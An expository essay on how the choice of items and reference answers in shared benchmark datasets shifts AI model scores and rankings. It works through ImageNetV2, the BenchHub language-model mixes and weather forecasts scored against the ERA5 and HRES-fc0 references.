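# How shared reference datasets shape which AI models look accurate, and whether AI safety suites repeat their selection effects

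## What a reference dataset is, and when its selection changes a ranking

A reference dataset is a shared collection of cases, each paired with an answer or measurement that a research community treats as true. Each case, such as a photograph, exam question, programming task or prompt, is an *item*. The recorded answer is the item's *reference answer*, which many researchers call the "ground truth", although it can be wrong. Researchers run an AI model on the items and report how often, or how closely, its outputs match the reference answers. A *benchmark* is a reference dataset plus a rule for scoring models on it, and an *evaluation suite* is a set of benchmarks or tasks that testers run together and report as one assessment.

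*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where surveyors cut a groove into a fixed surface and measured other heights from it. Unlike the height of a groove, the contents of a reference dataset depend on somebody's choices, and a different selection of photographs or questions could have changed the same models' scores or ranking. These choices also matter outside research, because testers now use shared suites to judge whether models are safe. Eriksson and colleagues note that benchmarks also help determine which general-purpose models count as carrying systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

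### Who builds reference datasets, and why fields share them

Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of benchmarking in a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwriting recognition, and mailed his data to other researchers. The practice became a norm in the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that by then the US defence research agency DARPA had paid for two decades of AI projects that delivered far less than they promised, and it wanted a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. It adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, in which everyone builds systems for the same narrow problem from the same public data, and the funder scores the systems on data the builders have not seen. Most benchmarks still have the parts this framework requires: a defined problem, a dataset split into training and test parts, a scoring rule and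 a public table of results.

Academics now build many of the benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, counted 230 papers by academics alone, 186 by mixed teams from universities and companies, and 33 by companies alone. Only 23 of the papers compared their benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, though the reviewers judged another 119 benchmarks to be realistic already.

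*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) gives two practical reasons for fields to share datasets. A well-funded institution can cover the cost of collecting and labelling data for everyone else, and a single agreed number lets a whole community see who is ahead without waiting for slower judgements such as peer review. The drawback is that use becomes concentrated in datasets from a few institutions. More than half of the 43,140 dataset uses in the paper's sample, which runs to June 2021, were of datasets introduced by just twelve institutions. In half of the research communities, at least 57.8% of the papers analysed used datasets built for a different task. One team's decision about what to leave out can therefore affect every model in a field, including models for problems the team never considered.

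### Items, answers and results

A *selection effect* is a difference between a measured result and the result on the intended population, caused by how people chose the items, the reference answers or the results.

Curators decide which candidate items enter a dataset, and they may drop duplicates, ambiguous cases or cases that look too easy. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, excludes images on which its annotators disagreed. Other curators use a *filter model*, whose answers determine which candidates enter. If they keep only the questions that the filter model got wrong, that model scores zero on the finished dataset, while a rival with different weaknesses scores above zero, regardless of which model is better overall.

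Curators also choose the reference answers. Weather researchers, for example, commonly score forecasts against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with the output of a physical model. A wrong reference answer affects two models' scores equally only if the models respond alike. Suppose model A truly answers 680 of 1,000 items correctly and model B 700, but 50 of the items have wrong reference answers. Both models answer 20 of those 50 correctly and lose the credit. On the other 30, A makes the same error as the curators, perhaps because it learned from the source they used, and gains credit for all 30. B makes the curators' error on only 5. The reported scores are then 69.0% for A and 68.5% for B, so the less accurate model ranks higher.

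Selection can continue after the dataset is finished, because developers decide which scores to publish. Freiesleben and Zezulka warn that when several benchmarks exist, researchers may pick the ones on which their own models happen to do best. If two models each lead on five of the same ten benchmarks, a reader who sees only one model's announcement may see five wins and no losses.

### The covariance identity

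For items, a short piece of algebra shows exactly how much a selection can move the gap between two models. Take a pool of candidate items that stands for the intended population. Let D be A's score minus B's score on an item, so that D is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 if they do equally well. Let w be the item's chance of inclusion in the dataset, and let E[ ] mean the average over the whole pool. The true gap is E[D]. In the finished dataset each item counts in proportion to its chance of getting in, so the measured gap is E[wD]/E[w]. The covariance of w and D, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together, is by definition E[wD] − E[w]E[D]. Substituting gives:

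measured gap = E[D] + Cov(w, D)/E[w]

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives this identity for survey samples and calls it a trivial variation on one that Hartley and Ross published in 1954. The compact form also appears in Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*. Both papers deal with population averages, such as vote shares, but the algebra also holds for units that are not people. If w records whether each item was included (1) or not (0), the identity is exact. If w is the probability that an item is included, the gaps from actual draws scatter around the value the identity gives.

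Selection therefore reverses a ranking only when inclusion correlates with the *difference* between the models, in the direction that favours the weaker one, and strongly enough for the covariance term to exceed the true gap. An example with a pool of 1,000 candidate items of two types shows how weak that correlation can be.

| Type of item | Items in the pool | A's score | B's score | Average D | Items kept |
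|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 600 | 80% | 70% | +10 points | 600 |
| Y | 400 | 50% | 70% | −20 points | 100 |

B leads A by 70% to 68% on the full pool. The curators then keep all of X but only a quarter of Y, perhaps because type Y items are harder to check. If the 100 type Y items they keep are typical of their type, A now answers 530 of 700 items correctly and B answers 490, so A leads by 75.7% to 70%. In the identity, E[D] is −0.02, E[w] is 0.7 and the covariance is 0.054. Dividing the covariance by E[w] gives a shift of 0.077, which moves the gap from −0.02 to 0.057 in A's favour. The order flips when the curators keep fewer than 300 of the 400 type Y items. B's score stays at 70% throughout, so someone who tracked only B would not detect the selection.

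Now suppose the curators instead keep only the awkwardly worded items, which make up half of each type. Both models score 10 points below their average for the type on these items and 10 points above it on the rest. A falls to 58% and B to 60%. Both scores are 10 points too low as estimates for the pool, yet B still leads by two points, because inclusion is correlated with each model's accuracy but not with the difference between them.

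Selection can reverse a ranking more easily when the models' scores are close. Meng rewrites the covariance term as a product of three factors: the correlation between inclusion and the quantity of interest, the square root of (1 − f)/f, where f is the share of the pool that is included, and the standard deviation of the quantity. In the pool above, D has a standard deviation of about 0.65, assuming the two models' mistakes are independent within each type. If the curators keep 70% of the pool, a correlation of just under 0.05 between inclusion and D is enough to erase B's two-point lead. If they keep 10%, a correlation of about 0.01 is enough.

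Making a dataset bigger does little to protect against selection effects unless it comes close to covering the whole pool. Meng's example is a set of 2.3 million self-reported voting intentions from the 2016 US presidential election, about 1% of eligible voters. A correlation of roughly −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump made its estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400 people. Random variation does shrink as a test set grows, but it can change the winner when the test set is small. The Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition to predict how teenagers' lives turn out, had a small test set by machine-learning standards, and Freiesleben and Zezulka report that redrawing it at random changed the winner for school grades more than half the time.

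If the curators know that the pool is 40% type Y, they can reweight the dataset by counting each surviving Y item four times, which returns the scores to 68% and 70%. According to Kim and Wang, this kind of repair requires that every kind of item had some chance of inclusion and that, among items with the same known characteristics, inclusion did not depend on the outcome. Reweighting cannot repair a dataset that has no type Y items or one whose curators never recorded which type each item was.

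Whether selection distorts a ranking depends on the population the dataset is meant to represent. If the people who will use A and B only encounter items of type X, then A is the better model for them, and excluding Y doesn't distort the ranking. Meng makes the same point about survey data, which can be of very high quality for one purpose and useless for another. For many AI benchmarks, nobody has a list of the population. It is unclear, for example, what a complete list of hard exam questions would contain. Disputes about whether such a dataset is skewed are therefore partly about what it was supposed to represent.

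### When the answers or the models are compromised

The identity takes D as given, and Meng states that it applies only where the recorded values can be trusted. A wrong reference answer makes D itself wrong, as in the example of the 50 mislabelled items. Adjusting w cannot correct this, so someone has to check the answers.

*Data leakage*, an overlap between a model's training data and its test data, also changes D. A model trained on a test item may reproduce the answer without being able to handle a similar new item. Leakage that helps every model equally raises all scores together, but the order can change if one developer's training data contained more of the test than another's.

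The usual protection is a *hidden test set*, whose items the testing body withholds from developers and runs itself, much as DARPA did. This keeps the answers out of training data as long as the items stay secret. It doesn't affect which items the testing body chooses, and it makes that choice harder for outsiders to examine.

### Scores and rankings

A *score* is a model's measured accuracy, and a *ranking* is the order of models by score. *Position* (2025), which argues for designing tests specifically for AI, reports machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt's view that rankings often carry over from one dataset to another, and cites evidence from image recognition that scores do not. The paper limits the claim about rankings to models trained on the same data. Developers of large language models each assemble their own training data, so the stability of rankings on older image benchmarks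 does not automatically extend to these models.

Researchers use a *rank correlation* to measure how closely two rankings agree. It ranges from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version correlates the models' positions in the two lists, while Kendall's counts pairs of models. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) explains that a Kendall value of 0.80 means 90% of pairs are in the same order on both lists. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so 19 pairs have swapped order, and the top two models may be one of them.

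Ndzomga also gives some of the better recent evidence that rankings are stable. Ndzomga tested whether a subset of tasks could stand in for the full benchmark, using eight benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools). With the best method of choosing tasks, the Spearman correlation between the subset's ranking and the full ranking stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 under every test condition, while the share of the variation in scores that the subset could predict fell from 0.90 to 0.54 in the worst condition. However, the study compared subsets only with the full benchmark. If the benchmark's makers had left out most of the tasks on which one agent excels, a subset that matched the full ranking would repeat the resulting error.

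Other work finds rankings much less stable. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that the choice of benchmark tasks alone can significantly alter how algorithms compare. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) cites several other studies in which modest changes to the set of tasks produced different winners when many models were compared.

The identity may explain how both findings can hold. If one model does better than another on every type of item, no mix of those types can reverse their order. A reversal is possible only when each model does better on at least one type, as A and B do on types X and Y. Models that differ mainly in overall ability will therefore tend to keep their order even under heavy filtering, unlike models that are close overall but good at different things.

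## The ImageNet test set, whose images were chosen by annotator agreement

ImageNet's builders kept a photograph only if enough people agreed that it showed what its label said. Ambiguous photographs were therefore unlikely to be included, so a model's ImageNet score may overstate how well it recognises ordinary photographs. Two research groups have measured how much this kind of filter changes scores, and the first also published the rankings of 67 models before and after.

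### How the filter worked

The full ImageNet database holds more than 14 million images in almost 22,000 classes. Its builders took the classes from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, and entered each class's synonyms into image search engines to collect candidate images. They then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the definition of one class, such as African elephant, and a grid of candidates, and selected the images that matched the definition. An image entered the dataset if enough workers selected it, and the threshold varied by class.

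*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) defines an image's *selection frequency* as the share of workers who select it for its class. A low value can mean that the label is wrong, the object is hard to make out, or the class name is confusing. In that study, most images of African elephants scored between 0.8 and 1.0, while photographs of metal nails scored much lower because workers often thought the class meant fingernails.

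Most researchers use a smaller part of ImageNet, which the organisers of a yearly competition released in 2012. It has 1,000 classes, with 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers never published the answers for the test images, so most papers report accuracy on the validation images, called "the original test set" below. Competition scores had a large influence on the field. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that the neural network AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points in 2012, and that researchers adopted several now-standard training techniques because these raised ImageNet scores.

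### A second test set built the same way

To test whether those scores would hold on new photographs, Recht and colleagues repeated the process used to build the test set. They downloaded 208,145 candidate images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied nearly all of the original test set, searching the period just after ImageNet's builders had stopped collecting. They sorted the results by upload date rather than by Flickr's "relevance" ranking, which may use models trained on ImageNet. If it does, sorting by relevance would have made the search engine a filter model that mostly returned photographs such models already recognise.

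At least ten Mechanical Turk workers then judged each candidate. The researchers mixed images from the original test set into the same grids, so that the selection frequencies for old and new images came from the same workers. They needed new judgments of the old images because ImageNet's publications don't give the thresholds for each class, and workers in 2018 might have judged differently from workers in 2010. For each class, they sorted the original images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in matching proportions. If 40% of a class's original images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new images came from that bin.

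The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original images. Before running any model on it, the researchers checked every image by hand and replaced the incorrect ones.

They then scored 64 neural networks and three versions of an older technique on both test sets. Every model did worse on the new images. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the neural networks each lost between 10.3 and 13.6 points. Random sampling of 10,000 images would explain a difference of only one or two points.

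The later, higher-scoring models lost slightly less accuracy than the earlier ones, and each additional point on the original test set corresponded to about 1.1 additional points on the new one. This is evidence against overfitting to the test set as the explanation for the drop. Researchers had spent years adjusting their models to do well on the same 50,000 images, and if that had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, since more of this adjustment had gone into them. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting might still have inflated all the scores by a similar amount, which they could not detect by comparing models.

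They thought it more likely that the new images were harder, and built two more test sets from the same candidates to see how much the choice of images mattered. One contains images that at least 70% of workers selected, and the other contains the ten images in each class that workers selected most often.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
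|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most-selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, and in each set, more than 70% of workers selected each image on average. Yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first set and the last. That gap is about as wide as the range of scores among the neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and two networks of similar accuracy. Recht and colleagues estimate that they could have built an even harder set from correctly labelled images that, on average, more than half of workers selected.

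Filtering images by annotator agreement therefore has a large selection effect, making models look more accurate than they would be on all recognisable photographs of a class.

The models ranked almost the same on ImageNetV2 as on the original test set. Of the 67 models, 32 kept exactly the same position, and none moved more than five places. The Spearman correlation, calculated from the published positions, is about 0.997. It is this high partly because the models' original scores ranged widely, from 21% to 83%. The original first-placed model came third and the fourth came first, but the top four all scored between 72.1% and 72.2% on the new images, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so their order there means little.

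One of the larger changes in rank may be real, since a network called BN-Inception gained five places both on ImageNetV2 and on the set with a frequency of at least 0.7. This is weak evidence, because both sets come from the same pool of candidates and both comparisons use the same original score.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can move this much while the order holds. Suppose that every image has a difficulty τ and every model a skill s, and that the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a model's accuracy is

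accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

For any μ and σ, a model with more skill gets a higher score, because it is more likely to get any given image right. On a test set with μ = 0 and σ = 1, models with skills of 1 and 1.5 score 76% and 86%. If curators replace the images with harder ones, so that μ rises to 0.5, the scores drop to 64% and 76%, and the better model's lead grows from about 10 points to 12.

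Recht and colleagues stress that this is an illustration and shouldn't be taken as the true explanation. It assumes that the same images are hard for all models.

### Why matching on ten votes picked harder images

The new images were harder than the old ones, although they were supposed to have the same selection frequencies. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy to the matching itself. Ten votes give only a rough measure of an image's *true* selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. When researchers pick images that received many votes, they also pick some that received more votes than their true selection frequency would predict.

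The size of this effect depends on the candidate pool. Suppose that 90% of its images have a true frequency of 0.5 and the other 10% have a true frequency of 0.8. The probability of getting exactly 8 votes out of 10 is 4.4% for an image of the first type and 30.2% for an image of the second. Images of the first type with 8 votes therefore make up 0.9 × 4.4% ≈ 4.0% of the pool, and those of the second type make up 0.1 × 30.2% ≈ 3.0%. More than half of the images with 8 votes have a true frequency of only 0.5, and the average for all images with 8 votes is about 0.63.

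Images already in ImageNet come from a better pool because they have already passed a filter. If the proportions there are reversed, with 90% at 0.8 and 10% at 0.5, images that get 8 votes out of 10 have an average true frequency of about 0.80. Matching an 8-vote original with an 8-vote candidate then replaces a 0.80 image with a 0.63 image, on average, even though the votes are identical. Collecting more votes nearly removes this gap in the example, since images that get 32 votes out of 40 have an average true frequency of about 0.80 in both pools.

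Real selection frequencies take many values, and there the problem fades more slowly. Engstrom and colleagues worked out a version in which the true frequencies in the candidate pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The original dataset follows a similar curve that leans towards higher frequencies. If n workers vote on each image, the matched dataset turns out to be a blend of the two curves:

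- a share n/(n + α + β) has the frequencies of the original dataset, as intended;
- a share (α + β)/(n + α + β) has the frequencies of the unfiltered candidate pool.

With the paper's illustrative values, α = β = 2, 29% of the new dataset still resembles the unfiltered pool after ten votes, and 9% does after forty.

Recht and colleagues could not have noticed this from their averages of 0.73 and 0.71, because they used the same votes to choose the new images and to measure them. Engstrom and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 40 new workers about each image in ImageNetV2 and about a sample of the original test set. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new images were harder for people to confirm, although they had seemed slightly easier.

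Both averages are well above those in the first study, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and accepted only workers with a good record. To check that the change of workers hadn't caused the gap, they reanalyzed the votes Recht and colleagues had collected. When they matched with five votes per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as it should if noise in the votes was the cause. They also matched images using five of the votes and measured the chosen images' selection frequency with the rest. The votes used for matching overstated that frequency by two to three points.

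Engstrom and colleagues then estimated what accuracy would be if ImageNetV2 had the same true selection frequencies as the original test set. They did this by reweighting the images in three ways, each of which removes more of the noise than the one before:

| Method | Remaining gap in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points (± 1.0) |
| Reweighting by the observed share of 40 votes | 5.7 points |
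| The same, with a standard correction for small numbers of votes (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| Fitting a statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

By the last estimate, the mismatch in selection frequency caused about 8 of the 11.7 points. That estimate depends on the shapes chosen for the fitted curves, although Engstrom and colleagues report that it changed little when they made the curves more or less flexible. The remaining 3.6 points may also be an overestimate, because some workers select more images than others whatever they are shown, and the correction ignores this extra noise. The original images had also satisfied two sets of workers several years apart, while the new ones had satisfied only one. Some real overfitting or other differences between the photographs could account for the rest.

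Both studies find that accuracy depends heavily on how readily people confirm an image's label. They disagree on whether ImageNetV2 matched the original test set in that respect, and the fresh votes are good evidence that it didn't. The correction also affects the argument about overfitting. With it, one additional point on the original test set corresponds to 1.01 points (± 0.09) on the new one, so there is no longer clear evidence that better models lose less accuracy on the new set. They don't lose more either, and the scores still lie close to a straight line, so the correction gives no reason to think that the ranking was wrong.

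Anyone who replicates a dataset this way can avoid much of the problem by collecting a second, independent set of votes for the chosen images. Comparing the two sets would have shown the mismatch before anyone ran a model.

### The case that rankings survive

If filtering moves all scores together, it does little harm to someone who only wants to know which model is best. Freiesleben and Zezulka make this argument for ImageNet. They think that its scores are a poor guide to accuracy on other images, but that its rankings are good enough to track progress in image classification.

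Freiesleben and Zezulka draw on several results besides those of Recht and colleagues. In 2019, Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other image-classification tasks and found that they ranked in almost the same order. On LAIONet and ImageNot, two newer alternatives to ImageNet with different images, accuracy fell sharply while rankings stayed stable, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. The ImageNot study, by Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt, changed the training data as well as the test set. They took six well-known learning algorithms that had each raised scores on ImageNet, trained them on ImageNot, and found similar gains.

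Rankings also stay largely the same when the scoring rule changes, whether a model gets one guess, five guesses, or credit for any plausible label. ImageNet records only one label per image, but by one estimate that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, about 20% of its images have more than one plausible label. The differences between models shrank in one study that used several expert labels per image, so some of the progress on ImageNet may have come from learning which plausible label the dataset records.

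Together these results are strong evidence that image classifiers tend to keep their ranking from one dataset to another. ImageNot matters most, because a model can't do well on it merely by having adapted to ImageNet's photographs. But it compares only six learning algorithms, which make 15 pairs. If the rankings on the two datasets were unrelated, all six algorithms would fall in the same order by chance one time in 720, so a matching order is good evidence that some of the same things improve accuracy on both. It's much weaker evidence about the order of two algorithms that are nearly tied.

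The choice of algorithms also introduces a selection effect, since all six are known for having done well on ImageNet. The comparison can show that their success carried over, but not whether researchers abandoned algorithms that did poorly on ImageNet and would have done better elsewhere.

The models in these comparisons were also fairly similar. Almost all of the 67 in the replication were convolutional networks, which process an image by applying the same small filters across it, and they were trained on the same 1.2 million images. Recht and colleagues noticed that such networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset they also replicated. Models that fail on the same images will keep the same ranking under almost any method of selecting test images. Language models don't share their training data, so they are a harder test of the argument.

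### Language models on different mixes of questions

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) provides such a test. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 language-model benchmarks with 839,000 items in ten languages. A small language model labeled each item by subject, by the skill it requires, and by whether it depends on knowledge of a particular culture. In a checked sample, about 87% of the subject labels were correct. Researchers can use the labels to draw test sets with more of one kind of question and fewer of another.

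The researchers tested the same 15 open-weight models, from five families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Olmo), on four mixes of questions. For each mix, they drew 100 test sets of 1,000 items from the same pool. One mix was random and one was balanced across subjects. The other two copied the subject mixes of MixEval, a general-purpose benchmark, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MixEval but only about a quarter of Chatbot Arena.

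The researchers compared each model's 100 rankings under one mix with its 100 rankings under another. With 15 models and six pairs of mixes, this gave 90 comparisons in each language. The rankings differed by more than chance would explain in 53.3% of the English comparisons and 54.4% of the Korean ones.

With 100 draws on each side, the test can detect very small changes, so this result doesn't mean that half the models swapped places. A model that came fifth in every draw under one mix, and fifth in 80 draws and sixth in 20 under another, would count as different, although its average position moved by only a fifth of a place. Scores also moved modestly. The average model's accuracy differed between its best and worst mix by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean.

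The study mentions cases in which the leaderboard's overall structure is preserved, but its main text gives no rank correlation between the four mixes, so it's hard to say how stable the whole ranking was. Its examples of practical use suggest that the top was fairly stable. For an English legal chatbot, the researchers drew a test set of legal reasoning questions and compared its ranking with that of the subject-balanced mix. The top two models swapped places, and four of the top five were the same in both rankings. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the top two kept their places and three of the top five were the same.

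Rankings changed much more when the researchers compared whole subjects. Between science questions and questions on art and sports, 29.5% of all pairs of models reversed their order. Ignoring ties, that corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.41, far below any in the ImageNet replications. Some reversals will be chance swaps between nearly equal models. Still, a benchmark of science questions and one of art and sports questions would often put different models ahead, and both might be called general tests. The mixes in the main experiment blend many subjects, which probably explains why they changed the rankings less.

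BenchHub's results therefore limit, but don't overturn, the argument that selection preserves model rankings. ImageNet's filter selected images that were easy to confirm, and the same images were easy for nearly all the models. The BenchHub mixes selected questions by subject, and language models differ in which subjects they are good at. In terms of the covariance identity, subject is correlated with the difference between models, whereas ease of confirmation on ImageNet mostly wasn't. This supports the study's proposal that evaluators state which mix of questions they intend to represent and choose items to fit it, because a general ranking may not identify the best model for a particular use.

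The BenchHub experiment didn't test a filter based on agreement. Dropping disputed items, as some builders of safety benchmarks do, might still change the ranking of language models as little as it changed the ranking of image classifiers. That would depend on whether language models tend to fail on the same disputed items. There is less reason to expect shared failures on questions where people disagree because their values differ than on photographs of nails.

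## Weather forecasts scored against a reconstruction of past weather

Weather stations are too sparse for researchers to check a global forecast against measurements alone, so most check it against a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that gives temperature, wind and pressure for every cell of a global grid. Most AI weather models also learned to forecast from a reanalysis, so they may have learned its errors, which a test against that reanalysis counts as correct. ImageNet rankings barely moved when researchers rebuilt the test set, but in weather forecasting, changing the reference dataset has reversed the order of AI and physics-based models on record-breaking heat.

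### How ERA5 is made

The standard reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It has hourly data from 1940 to the present on a grid with cells about 30 km across. ECMWF builds it in 12-hour windows. For each window, it runs a short forecast from the previous one, using a 2016 version of its physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). It then adjusts that forecast to fit the window's observations, which include direct measurements and satellite data. The result stays close to the measured weather where observations are plentiful, but depends more on the physical model, including its errors, where they are sparse.

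ERA5 suits AI developers because it offers decades of weather data without gaps. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi were all trained on ERA5 data starting in 1979. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a widely used public benchmark, also uses ERA5 as its ground truth. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) went further and required AI climate models to train only on ERA5, then scored them against it. They acknowledged that observations poorly constrain some ERA5 variables, including precipitation.

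WeatherBench 2 tests models on the weather of 2020, which was not in the training data for these three models, so this isn't data leakage in the usual sense. But because the same procedure produced the reference values for 2020 and for the training years, an error that recurs from year to year will be in both.

### When a model shares the reference's errors

Suppose a reference dataset is always 2 °C too cool in one mountain valley, and model A learned from that dataset but model B did not.

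| Day | True temperature | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 °C | 18 °C | 19 °C | 21 °C |
| 2 | 24 °C | 22 °C | 21 °C | 23 °C |
| 3 | 27 °C | 25 °C | 24 °C | 28 °C |
| 4 | 23 °C | 21 °C | 22 °C | 22 °C |

Model B is always within 1 °C of the true temperature, while model A misses it by 2 °C on average. When both are scored against the reconstruction of past weather, the average error is 1 °C for A and 2 °C for B, so A ranks higher even though it is less accurate.

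The same thing can be written as a formula. Let e be a model's error and r the reference's error, both measured from the true temperature. The squared error that a tester measures is

E[(e − r)²] = E[e²] + E[r²] − 2E[er]

The first term is the model's real squared error, and the second is the same for every model. The third term lowers the measured error of any model whose mistakes tend to match the reference's. The sum is 5 + 4 − 8 = 1 for A and 1 + 4 − 0 = 5 for B.

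Rasp and colleagues note that ERA5 is a model simulation and is closer to the truth for some variables than for others. Its precipitation values sometimes differ greatly from rain-gauge readings, so they advise caution with the rainfall scores.

ERA5 also contains information that a real forecaster would not have. ECMWF fitted ERA5's midnight state to observations made up to nine hours later, whereas an operational forecast can use only three hours of later observations. GraphCast's developers compared forecasts started when ERA5 includes nine hours of later observations with forecasts started when it includes only three, and found that the error differed by up to 5%. WeatherBench 2 uses the more favourable nine-hour start times, partly because important comparison forecasts exist only for those.

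The scores also reflect how ECMWF assembles ERA5, which it does in 12-hour windows. The AI models' errors, relative to those of the physical model, zigzag every six hours as the forecast gets longer, and Rasp and colleagues attribute this to the windows. Within a window, an AI model only has to imitate the version of IFS used to produce ERA5. Across a boundary, it also has to predict how new observations will change the reconstruction, which is harder.

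WeatherBench 2 scores the current IFS against *HRES-fc0*, the starting state ("forecast hour zero") of HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. Scoring it against ERA5 would be unfair, because its starting conditions differ from ERA5's, so it would have an error before its forecast began. But using HRES-fc0 gives the AI and physical models different reference answers. For a closer comparison, the benchmark also includes forecasts that ECMWF made by running the older IFS version from ERA5 starting states, which can fairly be scored against ERA5.

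### Seven models against Indian weather stations

Testing forecasts against measurements that developers haven't trained on is one way to avoid what *MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) calls a "circular" evaluation. *MAUSAM* compared the 2022 forecasts of seven AI models with readings from 458 weather stations in India, and with ERA5 and HRES forecasts for the same region. Six models had their lowest average errors against ERA5. The seventh, Microsoft's Aurora, was trained on sixteen datasets and came closest to HRES.

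Every model did worst against the stations. Errors in temperature and wind were 15–45% larger than against ERA5. For forecasts 15 days ahead, the paper reports errors about twice as large, which seems inconsistent with that range. Some of the gap would remain even if ERA5 and the models were flawless, because a station measures the air at one spot, while a forecast describes a cell about 25 km across.

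Station measurements can also be wrong. The AI models predicted slightly more monsoon rain than Indian gauges recorded, and Gupta and colleagues think the gauges probably caught too little. The models' rainfall also correlated more strongly with ERA5 than with the gauges, although ERA5 uses no rainfall measurements from India, as one would expect if the models had learned ERA5's version of Indian rain. The study is good evidence that scoring against ERA5 makes AI forecasts look more accurate than they are where people measure the weather. It is weaker evidence about rankings, since a gap that affects all seven models may not change their order.

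### Record heat under two references

Rankings do change for extreme heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two Google AI models, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2, with the 50-member IFS ensemble. All three produce an *ensemble*, a set of slightly different forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. The comparison covers forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead. All the forecasts started from ECMWF's operational estimates of the current weather.

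A case counted as a heat record if the temperature in a grid cell exceeded the 1979–2017 ERA5 maximum for that cell, month and hour. Using these thresholds for both datasets, ERA5 contains 622,799 record-breaking cases in 2022 and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. That is about half of the ERA5 records and only 40% of the HRES-fc0 records. The datasets disagree less than these shares suggest, because many of the unmatched records fall on similar days in nearby cells.

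Part of the difference between HRES-fc0 and ERA5 comes from resolution. HRES-fc0 has a resolution of 9 km and ERA5 31 km, so ERA5 smooths out temperature differences between peaks and valleys. (The paper's appendix gives these figures correctly, but Section 2.5 seems to swap them.) HRES-fc0 is also warmer than ERA5 in some regions, where it crosses an ERA5 threshold more easily, and cooler in others.

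Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none). Measured against HRES-fc0, both AI models clearly beat the IFS ensemble. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for records was 24% better than the ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. The observed temperature was higher than every member of the IFS ensemble had forecast in 39–45% of records. The equivalent figures were 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen, with each range covering different forecast lead times.

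Most of that lead disappeared against ERA5. The AI models still had better Brier scores for records at 12:00 UTC, when it is day over most land, but the IFS ensemble did better at 00:00 UTC, when it is mostly night. Most of the AI models' deficit came from records that exist only in HRES-fc0. The AI models gave these events much higher probabilities than the IFS did, which improved their scores against HRES-fc0 but counted as false alarms against ERA5.

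Both AI models had trained on HRES-fc0 data. An earlier version of GenCast, which trained only on ERA5 and started its forecasts from ERA5, showed the opposite pattern in a test on 2020. It was the worst model when scored against HRES-fc0, but it clearly beat that year's IFS ensemble when scored against ERA5.

GenCast's reversal involves a different year and different starting conditions, so it can't show on its own that training caused the change. In a simpler experiment that comes closer, the researchers applied a standard statistical correction to the IFS ensemble, adjusting the average and spread of its forecasts in each grid cell. When they fitted the correction to HRES-fc0 and scored the forecasts against the same reference, it reduced the overall error three days ahead by 14%. Against ERA5, the same corrected forecasts were no better than the raw ones. When the researchers refitted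 the correction to ERA5, the IFS ensemble had lower overall error against ERA5 than both of the newer AI models. The underlying physical forecasts were the same throughout, so fitting them to the local peculiarities of one reference was enough to change their place in the ranking.

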